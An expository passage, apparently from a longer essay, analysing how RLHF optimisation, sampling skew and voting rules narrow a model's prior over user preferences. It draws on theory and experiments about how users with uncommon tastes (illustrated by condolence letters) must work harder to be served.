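The two factors also bias the preference prior in different ways. Sampling skew produces a directional bias, shifting the centre of the model's prior away from the centre of the population's preferences. Optimization produces a censoring bias, making the prior narrower than the population's preferences and giving too little weight to uncommon ones. This can happen even if the sample is perfectly representative.

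The reference model may also be skewed. Suppose it writes secular letters 90% of the time, while 55% of annotators prefer religious ones. At β = 0.2, training raises the share of religious letters from 10% to only 23%, so most letters remain secular despite the majority's preference. A smaller β would give the annotators' preferences more weight, but it would also amplify any error in the sample.

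Optimization also amplifies the effects of the Borda count. Suppose the reference model in the three-letter example writes each letter equally often. If 60% of annotators are secular-minded and β is 0.2, the trained model writes the prayer letter 82% of the time and the secular letter 18%. If the secular-minded group grows by ten points to 70%, the secular letter's share rises by 51 points to 69%.

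A developer should sometimes want the model to give the majority's answer more often than annotators did. If 80% of annotators pick the correct answer to a sum and the rest misread the question, the model should give the correct answer every time. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. But a developer can't tell from an unlabelled 80-20 split whether the 20% made a mistake or have different tastes.

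Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the model writes two kinds of letter equally often and N is 8, the lower-scoring kind appears only when all eight drafts are of that kind, or once in 256 requests. The size of the majority makes no difference here, so a kind of letter that 51% of annotators prefer would appear 99.6% of the time.

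### What real training changes

The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, approximates this ideal when it runs nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. A model that stops earlier keeps more of its original variety. The 99.6% figure therefore measures how strongly the objective favours secular letters but does not predict what a particular chatbot will write.

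Published values of β are also hard to compare, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A model chooses among many possible letters, not just two. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization makes a feature such as religious language more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference model's outputs. When β is small, a few responses with very high scores can determine whether the correlation is positive. A few very high-scoring religious letters could therefore make religious language more common even if religious letters scored worse on average. If the reference model almost never writes religious letters, the change will usually be small.

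A real reward model cannot score each letter separately, because the same parameters determine all the scores. As a result, it can rank the sermon above the prayer letter even when everyone prefers the prayer letter. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for reward models that add up weighted features of a response. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and covers a broad class of loss functions, including the usual one. It shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

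Prompts often contain information about the user. If a request mentions that the woman who died sang in the parish choir, annotators will probably choose the religious letter more often, and the reward model can learn to score it higher for that prompt. The voting then concerns only the information missing from the prompt, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context".

Large datasets average out individual mistakes, but not errors that many annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about annotators who work in distress. Its parameter values are illustrative, so it shows how such a bias could survive in a large dataset but does not measure an actual bias.

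### What a perfectly representative sample would not fix

Even if a developer recruits annotators whose preferences match the target population exactly, the model will underrepresent the minority's preference. At β = 0.1, the 45% of people who want a religious letter would get one 12% of the time. The comparisons also lose most of the information about how much each person cares.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the loss with two responses, which could be condolence letters with and without a joke. Nine in ten people slightly prefer the letter with the joke, valuing it at 1 and the plain one at 0.5. The other tenth also value the plain letter at 0.5 but find the joke offensive and value that letter at −10. The plain letter has the higher average value, at 0.5 compared with −0.1. But the letter with the joke wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it, and at β = 0.2 the ideal solution would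 include the joke in 77% of letters.

The offended tenth have little influence because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. If a person values one letter 5 points above another, the formula gives a 99.3% chance that they choose it. Doubling the gap to 10 points raises the chance only to 99.995%, so the extra strength of feeling barely changes the data.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that even with unlimited, representative comparisons from more than one annotator, no RLHF algorithm can recover the average reward for every possible population. Shirali and colleagues showed that the ranking of responses by average reward cannot always be recovered either. Their proof covers any case with at least two responses, two types of user and choice probabilities that change continuously with reward. It also assumes that the data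 do not show which judgements came from the same person. Extra information could therefore help, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time annotators take to choose as a measure of how strong their preferences are.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much the missing information could cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the satisfaction that was possible. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with k times the gap between the two values in place of the gap in scores. The constant k says how reliably people choose what they value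 more. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty above.) Their analysis also assumes unlimited comparisons and a single prompt. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Someone who chooses a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time has a k of about 4.6, which makes D about 2.34.

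In the proof, a small minority values one response at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority values that response at 0 and gives every other response a tiny positive value. The group sizes are set so that every response wins half of its comparisons. The data therefore look the same whichever response the minority favors, and no method can do better than guess.

RLHF and DPO do worse than this minimum. When the penalty for leaving the reference model is negligible and the candidates in each comparison are drawn independently, their distortion is greater than D but no more than D², or about 5.5 in this example. In the worst case, users would then get only 18% of the possible average utility. For large k, the distortion of RLHF is at least about k, roughly twice the minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimizes win rates directly, reaches the minimum.

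When the limit on how far the model can move from the reference model is binding, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the two candidates in a comparison are not drawn independently. The exponential result relies on comparisons dominated by a response that the reference model almost never writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the candidates come from the reference model itself. These are all worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

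Even a model with a perfect distortion of 1 may serve a preference minority poorly, because it can achieve the highest possible average reward while giving some people nothing they want. Shirali and colleagues use average reward as their goal but acknowledge that the choice of goal is a social and policy question.

### Three causes of one symptom

A user who keeps getting secular letters cannot tell whether the cause is the sample, the voting rule or the optimization. In the example with two letters, 55% of the population and 75% of the sample preferred the secular one, and the model wrote it 99.6% of the time. Correcting the sample alone would lower that to 73%, and raising β to 1 alone would lower it to 75%. Doing both would give 55%. The voting rule has no effect here, because a Borda count and a majority vote always agree when there are only two options.

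The example with three letters shows the effect of the voting rule alone. With a representative sample, β = 1, and a reference model that writes all three letters equally often, there is neither sampling skew nor amplification. The secular letter, which 60% of people rank first, would still make up only 38% of the outputs, and the prayer letter 51%. Recruiting different annotators would not help, since these already match the population. A developer could detect the problem by refitting the reward model with fewer sermons among the candidates and checking whether the ranking changes.

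## How a model with the wrong prior reads a user's feedback

A user who wanted a religious letter but got a secular one can say so. The next letter will depend on both her request and the prior about user preferences that the model learned in training. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) calculated how much weight each would get if a model handled requests by Bayes' rule. Their analysis is purely mathematical, so it shows what a wrong prior would do in an otherwise perfect system. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way.

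### A request as a noisy measurement

Castro and colleagues describe a user's preference with a single number, θ. For condolence letters, θ could be how religious the user wants the letter to be, with higher numbers meaning more religious. Preferences in the population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average user's preference is 0 and about two thirds of users lie between −1 and 1.

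A woman at 2 wants a letter full of scripture. Only about one user in 44 wants a letter at least that religious, so her preference is unusual whatever her demographic group.

The woman at 2 cannot tell the model her exact preference, θ. The theory treats what she writes as a noisy signal, s, which is right on average and normally distributed with mean θ and variance σ_U². The variance is high if she asks only for "something more spiritual" and low if she writes two paragraphs about the psalms she has in mind and attaches an old letter of hers. The signal stands for the whole exchange, including later corrections and edits by hand, which the theory treats as one step.

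The model starts from a preference prior with mean μ_A and variance σ_A². It knows how precise the signal is, and it returns the letter with the smallest expected fidelity error, the squared distance between the output and θ. That letter is a weighted average of what she said and what the model expected:

output = [σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)] × s + [σ_U² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)] × μ_A

The model gives more weight to a user's feedback when that feedback is a more precise signal or when the model's prior is wider. If she gives no feedback, σ_U², the variance of her signal, is infinite, and the model produces μ_A, the default output.

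Precision takes effort. Castro and colleagues measure the information in a signal as

I = ½ ln(1 + σ_p² / σ_U²)

where σ_p² is the variance of preferences in the population. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Conveying θ exactly would take an infinite amount of information, so nobody who uses the model does it. The formula contains the population's variance but not the model's, which means that a given message takes the same effort whichever model receives it. A user pays λ for each nat, and λ is the interaction cost. It is low for someone whose chatbot makes explaining easy, or who cares a great deal about the result, and high for someone in a hurry.

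### The same message under three priors

Suppose the woman at 2 sends a signal with variance 1, which carries 0.35 nats of information. If the prior matches the population, the model weights her signal and the prior equally, so her expected output is 1.0, halfway between the scriptural letter she asked for and the average one. Her fidelity error is 1.25, of which 1.00 comes from this shortfall and 0.25 from noise in her signal that ends up in the letter.

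Now give the model a censored prior, with the right centre but a variance of only 0.25. Her words get a weight of 0.2, and the same message produces an expected output of 0.4. To get back to 1.0 she must cut the variance of her signal to 0.25, which is like sending four independent messages instead of one. That takes 0.80 nats. (Her fidelity error would then be 1.06, a little lower than before, because the narrow prior also suppresses noise. Matching the original 1.25 would take 0.73 nats.)

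A directional bias gives the prior the wrong centre but leaves its width unchanged. If μ_A is 1, the expected output for the woman at 2 is 1.5. A man at −2, who wants no phrase that hints at an afterlife, sends an equally precise message, but his expected output is −0.5, a mildly secular letter.

| Prior | Expected output, user at +2 | Fidelity error | Expected output, user at −2 | Fidelity error |
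|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: mean 0, variance 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | −1.0 | 1.25 |
| Censored: mean 0, variance 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.60 | −0.4 | 2.60 |
| Directional bias: mean 1, variance 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 2.50 |

The accurate prior and the censored prior produce the same default letter, so a developer who compared default outputs with the average preference would notice the directional bias but miss the censoring.

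### Accept the default, explain, or write it yourself

In the full theory, the woman chooses her effort, which has been fixed so far, to minimize the sum of fidelity error and λ × I. She can also write the letter herself, which eliminates fidelity error but carries a fixed penalty, Γ, that is the same for everyone.

Proposition 1 describes the result when the prior is accurate. It sorts users by their distance from the average preference. Those closest to the average accept the default, those further away explain what they want, and those further still may write the letter themselves. If λ is at least as large as σ_p², and nobody is already writing their own letters at that distance, the default stops being good enough at a distance of

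τ_d = √(σ_p²/2 + λ/4)

When λ is 1, this is 0.87. The table lists five users in order of increasing distance from the average and, for now, leaves out the option of writing the letter oneself.

| Distance from the average | Choice | Information sent (nats) | Fidelity error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | accept the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | accept the default | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
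| 1 | explain | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | explain | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 3 | explain | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

Total loss rises all the way down the table, so by that measure the most unusual users fare worst. Fidelity error, the gap between the final letter and what the user wanted, instead peaks at 0.87, among people just inside the region that accepts the default. The woman at 2 corrects the default because it would serve her so badly. A man at 0.8 would have liked a line of prayer but decides the letter will do and sends it without one.

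Martin, one of the three researchers, gave an example from his own work in Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023). He is a native French speaker and relies on the writing assistant Grammarly for his English. He said it saves him a lot of time, though what it writes is not exactly what he would have written.

Even if explaining took no effort, a vague message could increase the error for users near the average. A user 0.5 standard deviations from the average who accepts the default has a fidelity error of 0.25. If she sends a message with noise variance 1, her error rises to 0.31, because the noise adds more error than the information in the message removes. Castro and colleagues show that this can happen to anyone within 0.71 standard deviations of the average.

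When interaction takes little effort, users who explain at all do so at some length. With λ at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.75, and a user exactly at the threshold is equally well off saying nothing or sending about 0.49 nats of information. Sending an amount in between would be worse than either.

The number of people who work without the model depends on how much effort that takes (Γ). With λ at 1 and Γ at 1.4, the values Castro and colleagues use in their illustration, a user works alone only if she is more than about 4 standard deviations from the average, as roughly one person in 20,000 is. If Γ falls to 1, the cut-off drops to 1.45 standard deviations. Some 61% of users then accept the default, 24% explain themselves, and 15% write their own letters, including the woman at 2 standard deviations.

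There is some evidence that people weigh effort in roughly this way. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people preferred AI drafts for emails that took more effort to write, although they believed urgency drove their decisions. The effort finding fits the role of Γ, but the support is weak because a statistical model given the emails' attributes predicted people's choices with only about 60% accuracy. An email that is hard to write may also be hard to explain to a chatbot, which would make people less inclined to use an AI draft.

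Under Proposition 2, people who use the model get, on average, something more ordinary than they wanted. Only people who write their own letters avoid this. When λ is 1, the woman whose preference is 2 sends 0.76 nats of information, and her expected output is 1.57. She could bring the letter closer to 2, but the improvement would not be worth the extra effort. This pull towards the average occurs even when the model's prior is perfectly accurate.

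### Who pays for a biased prior

Proposition 3 identifies the prior that suits each user best. A user's loss always grows with the distance between her preference and the centre of the prior. For any given centre, the ideal prior has a standard deviation equal to that distance. If the woman at 2 sends a signal with variance 1, a prior variance of 4 suits her best and lowers her fidelity error from 1.25 to 0.80. For a user at 0.5 with the same signal variance, the best prior variance is 0.25, as in the example's censored prior, and her error falls from 0.31 to 0.20. The narrow prior helps her because it removes noise from her letter while barely moving it from where she wanted it.

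Ordinary users gain almost nothing from censoring, even though it looks like a transfer to them from unusual users, because most of them never send a message. The width of the prior only affects how much weight a message gets, and a user who accepts the default sends none. When λ is 1 and everyone uses the model, 61% of users accept the default under the accurate prior, and their loss is exactly the same under the censored prior.

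Only users who are less than one standard deviation from the average but still explain themselves could gain. When λ is 1, these are the roughly 7% of users between 0.87 and 1 standard deviations from the average, and they gain only if the censoring is slight. When the variance is cut to 0.25, they lose too, because messages have so little effect that the default region extends to about 1.04 and includes 70% of users. This amount of censoring makes 39% of users worse off and nobody better off.

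With the censored model, the woman at 2 mostly works harder, sending 1.23 nats instead of 0.76. Her total loss rises from 1.12 to 1.58, but her fidelity error hardly changes, going from 0.36 to 0.35. An auditor who examined only the finished letters would conclude that the censored model served her as well as the accurate one, because the harm was her extra effort. If she could write the letter herself at a loss of 1.4, she would use the accurate model but not the censored one, so an auditor of the censored model would have no letter of hers to examine.

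Castro and colleagues' result concerns harmless but rare preferences, such as wanting a condolence letter in comic verse. They do not count the benefits of censoring, such as preventing dangerous uses.

When the prior is biased in one direction, users whose preferences lie in that direction get what they want with less effort, while those on the other side must explain more, accept a worse letter or stop using the model. By Proposition 4, the average loss is lowest when the prior's centre matches the population's, but a small error in the centre barely raises it.

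Average satisfaction is a poor way to detect a small directional bias, even one that shifts everything people write with the model. If interaction takes so much effort that everyone accepts the default, the average fidelity error is 1 + μ_A², where μ_A is the bias. A bias of 0.1 raises this average only from 1 to 1.01, although it moves every letter by the full 0.1. The error falls from 4 to 3.61 for the user at 2 and rises from 4 to 4.41 for the user at −2, and such gains and losses cancel almost completely across the population.

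The users who lose most from a larger bias are not necessarily those who end up worst off. With a bias of 1, λ at 1 and no option of working alone, the man at −2 is now 3 units from the centre of the prior, and his loss rises from 1.12 to 1.28. The loss of a user at 0, whom the old default suited perfectly, rises from 0 to 0.85. The man at −2 still has the higher loss, but it rises less because he was already explaining himself and only has to explain a little more. If users could not adjust their effort and every signal's variance were held at 1, his fidelity error would rise more than that of the user at 0, by 1.25 compared with 0.25.

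Under the second part of Proposition 4, when everyone uses the model, the best prior for the population as a whole can be wider than the population's actual distribution of preferences. Castro and colleagues prove this for λ of at least 2σ_p² and find it numerically for the lower values they tried.

In the proven case, λ is at least 2 (with σ_p² = 1), so everyone within one standard deviation of the average accepts the default. Everyone who sends a message is therefore more than one standard deviation from the average and, by Proposition 3, would prefer a prior somewhat wider than the population distribution. A slight widening helps these users without harming the rest, who send no messages.

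When λ is lower, raising the prior variance makes some users worse off. With λ at 1 and the variance raised from 1 to 4, the loss for a user at 1 rises by about 0.11, because the model gives too much weight to the noise in her message. Total loss falls from 1.12 to 0.99 for a user at 2, and from 1.28 to 1.03 for a user at 3. Users within 0.87 are unaffected.

A prior that accurately describes the whole population minimises the expected error for a typical signal, but it is too narrow for the users who send signals, because they are not typical of that population. In the numerical examples, the best width for the prior also grows as interaction takes more effort. The result depends on everybody using the model. If the most unusual users write their own letters instead, they no longer benefit from the extra width, and the proposition does not cover that case.

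### Preferences with more than one dimension

Castro and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences have many dimensions, and expect their conclusions to carry over because the same forces act on each. That seems right, but having more dimensions changes who counts as unusual. Suppose letters varied in ten independent respects, such as length and formality, with λ at 1 for each. A user would accept the default in any one respect with probability 0.61, but fewer than one user in a hundred would accept it in all ten, so almost everyone would be unusual in at least one respect.

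Preferences are rarely independent, though, and *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies correlated ones. In its theory, an output has n yes-or-no features, and users fall into two clusters that want opposite things, apart from some individual variation. The model is given the size of the clusters but not which one a user belongs to. It can ask about individual features before it answers, but each question is as bad for the user as one wrong feature.

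In the simplest case, users split 90% to 10% between two clusters, with no individual variation. A model that gives everyone what the majority wants, without asking anything, gets 0.9n of n features right on average. If it asks one question, it learns the user's cluster and gets every feature right, for a net score of n − 1 after subtracting one point for the question. Asking raises the average score only when there are more than ten features. With fewer than ten, the policy with the best average score never asks, and it gets every feature wrong for a tenth of users.

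Badly served users can volunteer information in Castro and colleagues' theory, but in Park and colleagues' they can give it only if asked. Park and colleagues also tested their approach on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. When each question was penalised 0.3 times as much as a wrong answer, average utility peaked at four questions, but the outputs then favoured majority tastes and left considerable inequality between users. A stronger aversion to inequality raised the best number of questions to nine or ten. A small cluster of users can therefore fare badly even in a theory with many dimensions and no normal distribution, so the result does not depend on the particular mathematics of θ.

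### When the average preference is rare

With a normal distribution, the average preference is also the most common one, and preferences become rarer the further they are from it. Both may be false for condolence letters, where people may want either some religion or none. As one of their robustness tests, Castro and colleagues reran their simulations of repeated retraining on a population with two peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. They found that outputs still became less diverse.

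The account of a single interaction changes more, because the default is still the mean, 0, but only about 2% of this population wants anything within one unit of it. A user at 0 has the lowest loss, even though that preference is the rarest. The users who count as most unusual under the theory include half of each large group.

If the prior matches this population and a user's signal has variance 1, a signal of 1 produces an output of about 1.67. Under this prior, she probably belongs to the religious group, so the model moves her letter past her signal, towards the peak at 2. A normal prior with the same overall variance would have produced 0.81. A model pulls requests towards whatever is likely under its prior, which is the average only if preferences have a single peak in the middle.

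The default also depends on how the theory scores errors. Squared error penalizes large misses so heavily that, for a divided population, it favors a compromise that only partly suits each group, even if nobody likes it. A model after RLHF may instead write the majority's letter nearly every time, as in the earlier examples, which suits the larger group and fails the smaller one.

### What users know about the model

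The woman at 2 can choose the right amount of effort only if she knows how the model will interpret her message. Castro and colleagues assume that users know the prior, partly to show that the problems arise even among people who understand the model perfectly. They add that the assumption fits experienced users better.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a study in which people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions of empathy matched a measure of the model's internal activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68. But across the traits, they expected more of the desirable ones and less of the undesirable ones than the measure showed.

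*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared an ordinary chat window with versions that also displayed the model's internal state, in a trial with 246 participants. People who had the displays predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour better and were less overconfident. The improvement was modest and concerned traits such as toxicity and flattery rather than preferences, but it suggests that people miss a good deal about a model in ordinary conversation.

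In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) found that when an algorithm was "available, compact, and aligned", 61% of participants formed a mental picture that largely or completely matched how it worked. Under other conditions, fewer than 1% did. A preference prior spread across billions of numbers is unlikely to meet all three conditions.

A user who misjudges the prior can end up worse off than if she had not used the chatbot. Suppose the woman at 2 believes the prior is accurate when it is really the censored one. With λ at 1, she sends 0.76 nats, expecting an output of 1.57 and a total loss of 1.12, which is less than the loss of 1.4 from writing the letter herself. Her expected output is actually 0.95, and her loss is 1.93. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a general theorem that people who make decisions with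 advice from an AI system do worse than they would alone if the loss from misusing the advice exceeds its value.

In practice, she could read the disappointing letter and throw it away. Castro and colleagues simulated a version in which users decide whether to keep the output after seeing it. This option limits the damage from a bad letter, but she still loses the effort she spent explaining.

### What users know about themselves, and what they say

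The theory also assumes that the user knows her own θ. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models on a benchmark in which users form some of their preferences only during the conversation. All the models scored highly when given a complete statement of the user's preferences, but none reached that level by talking to the user. The first message from such a user is noisy because her preference is not yet fully formed, so wording it more carefully would not remove the noise.

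People may struggle to express the preferences they have. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent that saw a person's 13 choices predicted 74% of that person's later choices, and an agent that read their written instructions predicted 71%. Seeing two choices was enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the written instructions. Instructions written by an AI system did about as well as all 13 choices, so it was possible to write informative instructions, but people had trouble doing so.

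Castro and colleagues use the same λ for everyone in most of their results, but the effort needed to be understood seems to vary with the person and the method. About half of Ellis and Huang's participants communicated better through choices, a quarter communicated better in words, and the rest did equally well either way. People also often seem not to know which method is easier for them. When asked which agent should act for them, participants picked the better one no more often than chance. If unusual users are also poor at explaining themselves, the theory understates their losses, and if they have had more practice, it overstates them.

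Castro and colleagues also assume that users do not exaggerate, because they require every signal to centre on the true preference. Without this assumption, a user who knows that the model will give her words only half the weight could ask for twice as much. If the woman at 2 writes as though she were at 4, a model with an accurate prior gives her an expected output of exactly 2, and her fidelity error falls from 1.25 to 0.25 without her providing any more information.

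There is reason to think that users would exaggerate their feedback to compensate for a wrong prior. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of an evaluator who believes a response deserves a 3. An honest rating would bring the average of all ratings to 5, while an exaggerated one would bring it to 4. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) notes that tutorials already teach people to "train" their social media feeds by changing what they click on. But exaggeration has risks. A user who misjudges the prior will overshoot, and a model that adjusts for exaggeration will discount strong requests, including sincere ones.

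In Castro and colleagues' theory, only users at some distance from the average write anything, and those further out send more information. A model could therefore infer exactly how far a user is from the average from how much information she sends, and would only need to learn in which direction. But the theory lets the model use a message's precision only to decide how much weight to give the message, not as evidence about the user. Real models aren't restricted in this way, so a long and careful prompt might in principle bring the output closer to the user's preference than the formula predicts.

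### When the letter is simply bad

Castro and colleagues assume that any output is competent and differs from the user's ideal only in taste, and that a user who works alone produces exactly what she wants. The second assumption is reasonable for a journalist or a programmer, but not for someone writing a condolence letter in her third language, because the letter she could write herself may be further from what she wants than the model's default. The theory therefore overstates how attractive working alone is for her, and she may depend on the model no matter how badly its prior fits her preferences.

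Giving a model more information also improves fidelity less reliably than the formula implies. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models met 41.1% of the requirements a prompt left out by default. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Stating every requirement did not reliably help either, since models have a limited ability to follow many instructions and the requirements can conflict. In the theory, a user can always get as close to θ as she likes if she puts enough effort into being precise. With real models, the woman at 2 may spend an evening listing more requirements and still not get the letter she wants.

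## Whether real models weigh feedback as the theory predicts

The woman who wants a scriptural letter may ask for "something more spiritual" and get another secular one. In Castro and colleagues' theory, this happens because the model's prior outweighs a vague request. But a real model might also fail to use what she said earlier, or interpret her request correctly and still not write a letter that fits it.

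Experiments can distinguish these explanations. If the prior is too strong, enough evidence should eventually overcome it. If memory is weak, repeating the request just before the model writes should help. If the model fails to apply what it has registered, it should state the user's preference correctly when asked but still write a letter that doesn't follow it. Poor results for users with uncommon preferences don't show which fault is responsible, because all three push the output back towards the default.

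### Learning a traveller's tastes

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a task for which they could calculate the ideal response to feedback exactly. A language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and is then told which flight the user wanted. The user has a fixed preference for each feature, on a five-point scale from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

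They compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule. The program starts with all 624 users equally likely, rules out those who would have chosen differently, and recommends a flight using the average weights of the rest. Five choices, each among three flights, have only 243 possible outcomes, so even this program cannot tell all the users apart.

| Assistant | Correct after 1 round | Correct after 5 rounds |
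|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The best language model needed five rounds to reach the accuracy that the exact program reached after one.

A strong prior explains part of this. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes models that fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro about a new user, its answers favoured cheap, short and early flights. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's weights and its stated prior, with distances from 0 to about 2. When the researchers tested Gemma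 only on simulated users whose tastes matched those of real people, its accuracy rose from 37% to about 60% without any extra information about them, because its prior suited them better.

However, a strong prior cannot fully explain these results. The simulated users never make mistakes, so a single choice rules out every set of preference weights that would have led to a different flight, however probable that set seemed beforehand. In one case that Qiu and colleagues traced, Gemma kept assigning high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already contradicted. Giving it 30 rounds instead of five did not raise its accuracy either.

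Gemma also had trouble using a user's preferences to choose a flight, even though it could report much of what it had been told about the user. When the researchers told it in words what the exact program had concluded about the user, its recommendations were still correct only 38% of the time. They then asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and applied the exact program's decision rule to those ratings, which raised accuracy to 62%.

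### What Bayesian teaching changes

In Bayesian teaching, the researchers fine-tune a language model on conversations recorded from the exact Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. After training on 6,240 such conversations, Gemma 2 9B was correct 76% of the time after five rounds, Llama 3 8B 75% and Qwen 2.5 7B 68%. When the models were instead trained on conversations from an assistant that always knew the right answer, they reached only 61%, 62% and 53%, respectively.

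A teacher that makes mistakes works better because one that is right from the first round doesn't show a model what to conclude from little evidence. Random mistakes did not have the same effect, since Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones. The teacher's prior mattered less, and Gemma still reached 66% with a teacher whose prior was the opposite of its own.

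The training carried over to other tasks. On a shopping task with real products, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%, although training on the shopping task itself gave 84%. More important for preference minorities, the trained Gemma no longer did worse with users whose preferences were far from its prior.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, investigated why the trained Gemma still differs from the exact program. They used linear probes, simple statistical models that read a quantity off a network's internal activity, to decode the model's beliefs, meaning the probability it in effect assigned to each possible taste. Gemma with Bayesian teaching gave the same recommendation as the exact program 84% of the time. When the researchers put its decoded beliefs into the program's decision rule,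 agreement rose only to 86%, so the model was already making nearly the best use of its beliefs, and the remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves.

The version trained on right answers agreed with the program 69% of the time, and the same substitution raised this to 78%, so the model held information about users that it did not use. The researchers also overwrote part of each model's internal activity with the pattern for a different taste. The version with Bayesian teaching then usually changed its recommendations when the exact program would have, while the version trained on right answers performed close to chance. As Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may misread beliefs spread over many parts of the network. In that case, the beliefs are better than they appear.

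*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models to write down their beliefs. Before recommending a film, the model writes its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for every candidate. In principle, a user could then spot a wrong estimate and correct it directly.

The models in the flight experiments are small or have since been superseded, so the size of their shortfall is weak evidence of how far the best current systems fall short. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models trained to reason in words share the problem.

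### Reward models that see a user's history

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a personalised one receives information about the user, such as past choices, so it can score the same religious letter high for one person and low for another. This should protect users with minority preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does and also proposes a remedy.

The researchers simulated users on two datasets. In PersonalLLM, each of 100 users judged responses by a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, with nearly all of the weight on one model. The researchers measured how common a user's preferences were by how often other users agreed with that user's choices, and called the bottom 15% the minority. In DSP, 60% of 500 users preferred an academic style and 25% a business style. The other 15% were the minority, with 5% each preferring entertaining, literary or plain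 answers.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

VPL and GPO learn a compact description of each user from preference data, while P-RLHF adds a learned set of numbers for each user to the model's input. Every test was a choice between two responses, so guessing would score 50%. GPO scored 34% for minority users, so it usually predicted that they wanted the response they had rejected.

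A reward model that ranked the five DSP styles by popularity, regardless of the user, would be right in about 25% of minority cases, because the user's favourite style would lose to both common styles and win half its comparisons with the other rare ones. VPL and GPO did only slightly better than 25%, and about as well as the model with no user information, so they seem to have made little use of what they learned about these users.

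Some pull towards the majority would be reasonable. The academic style is 12 times as common as the literary one, so an ideal Bayesian would need evidence favouring the literary style by more than 12 to 1 before judging it more likely. But a few answers in verse that the user liked should easily provide that much, and the dataset had 20 training comparisons for each user.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which adds up errors over all comparisons. Majority users supply 85% or more of the comparisons, so a model can get most of them right by learning what the majority likes, and learning to recognise a rare taste reduces the total error only slightly. Conditioning on the user lets a reward model treat people differently, but doing so for people who supply little of the data barely improves its score on the objective.

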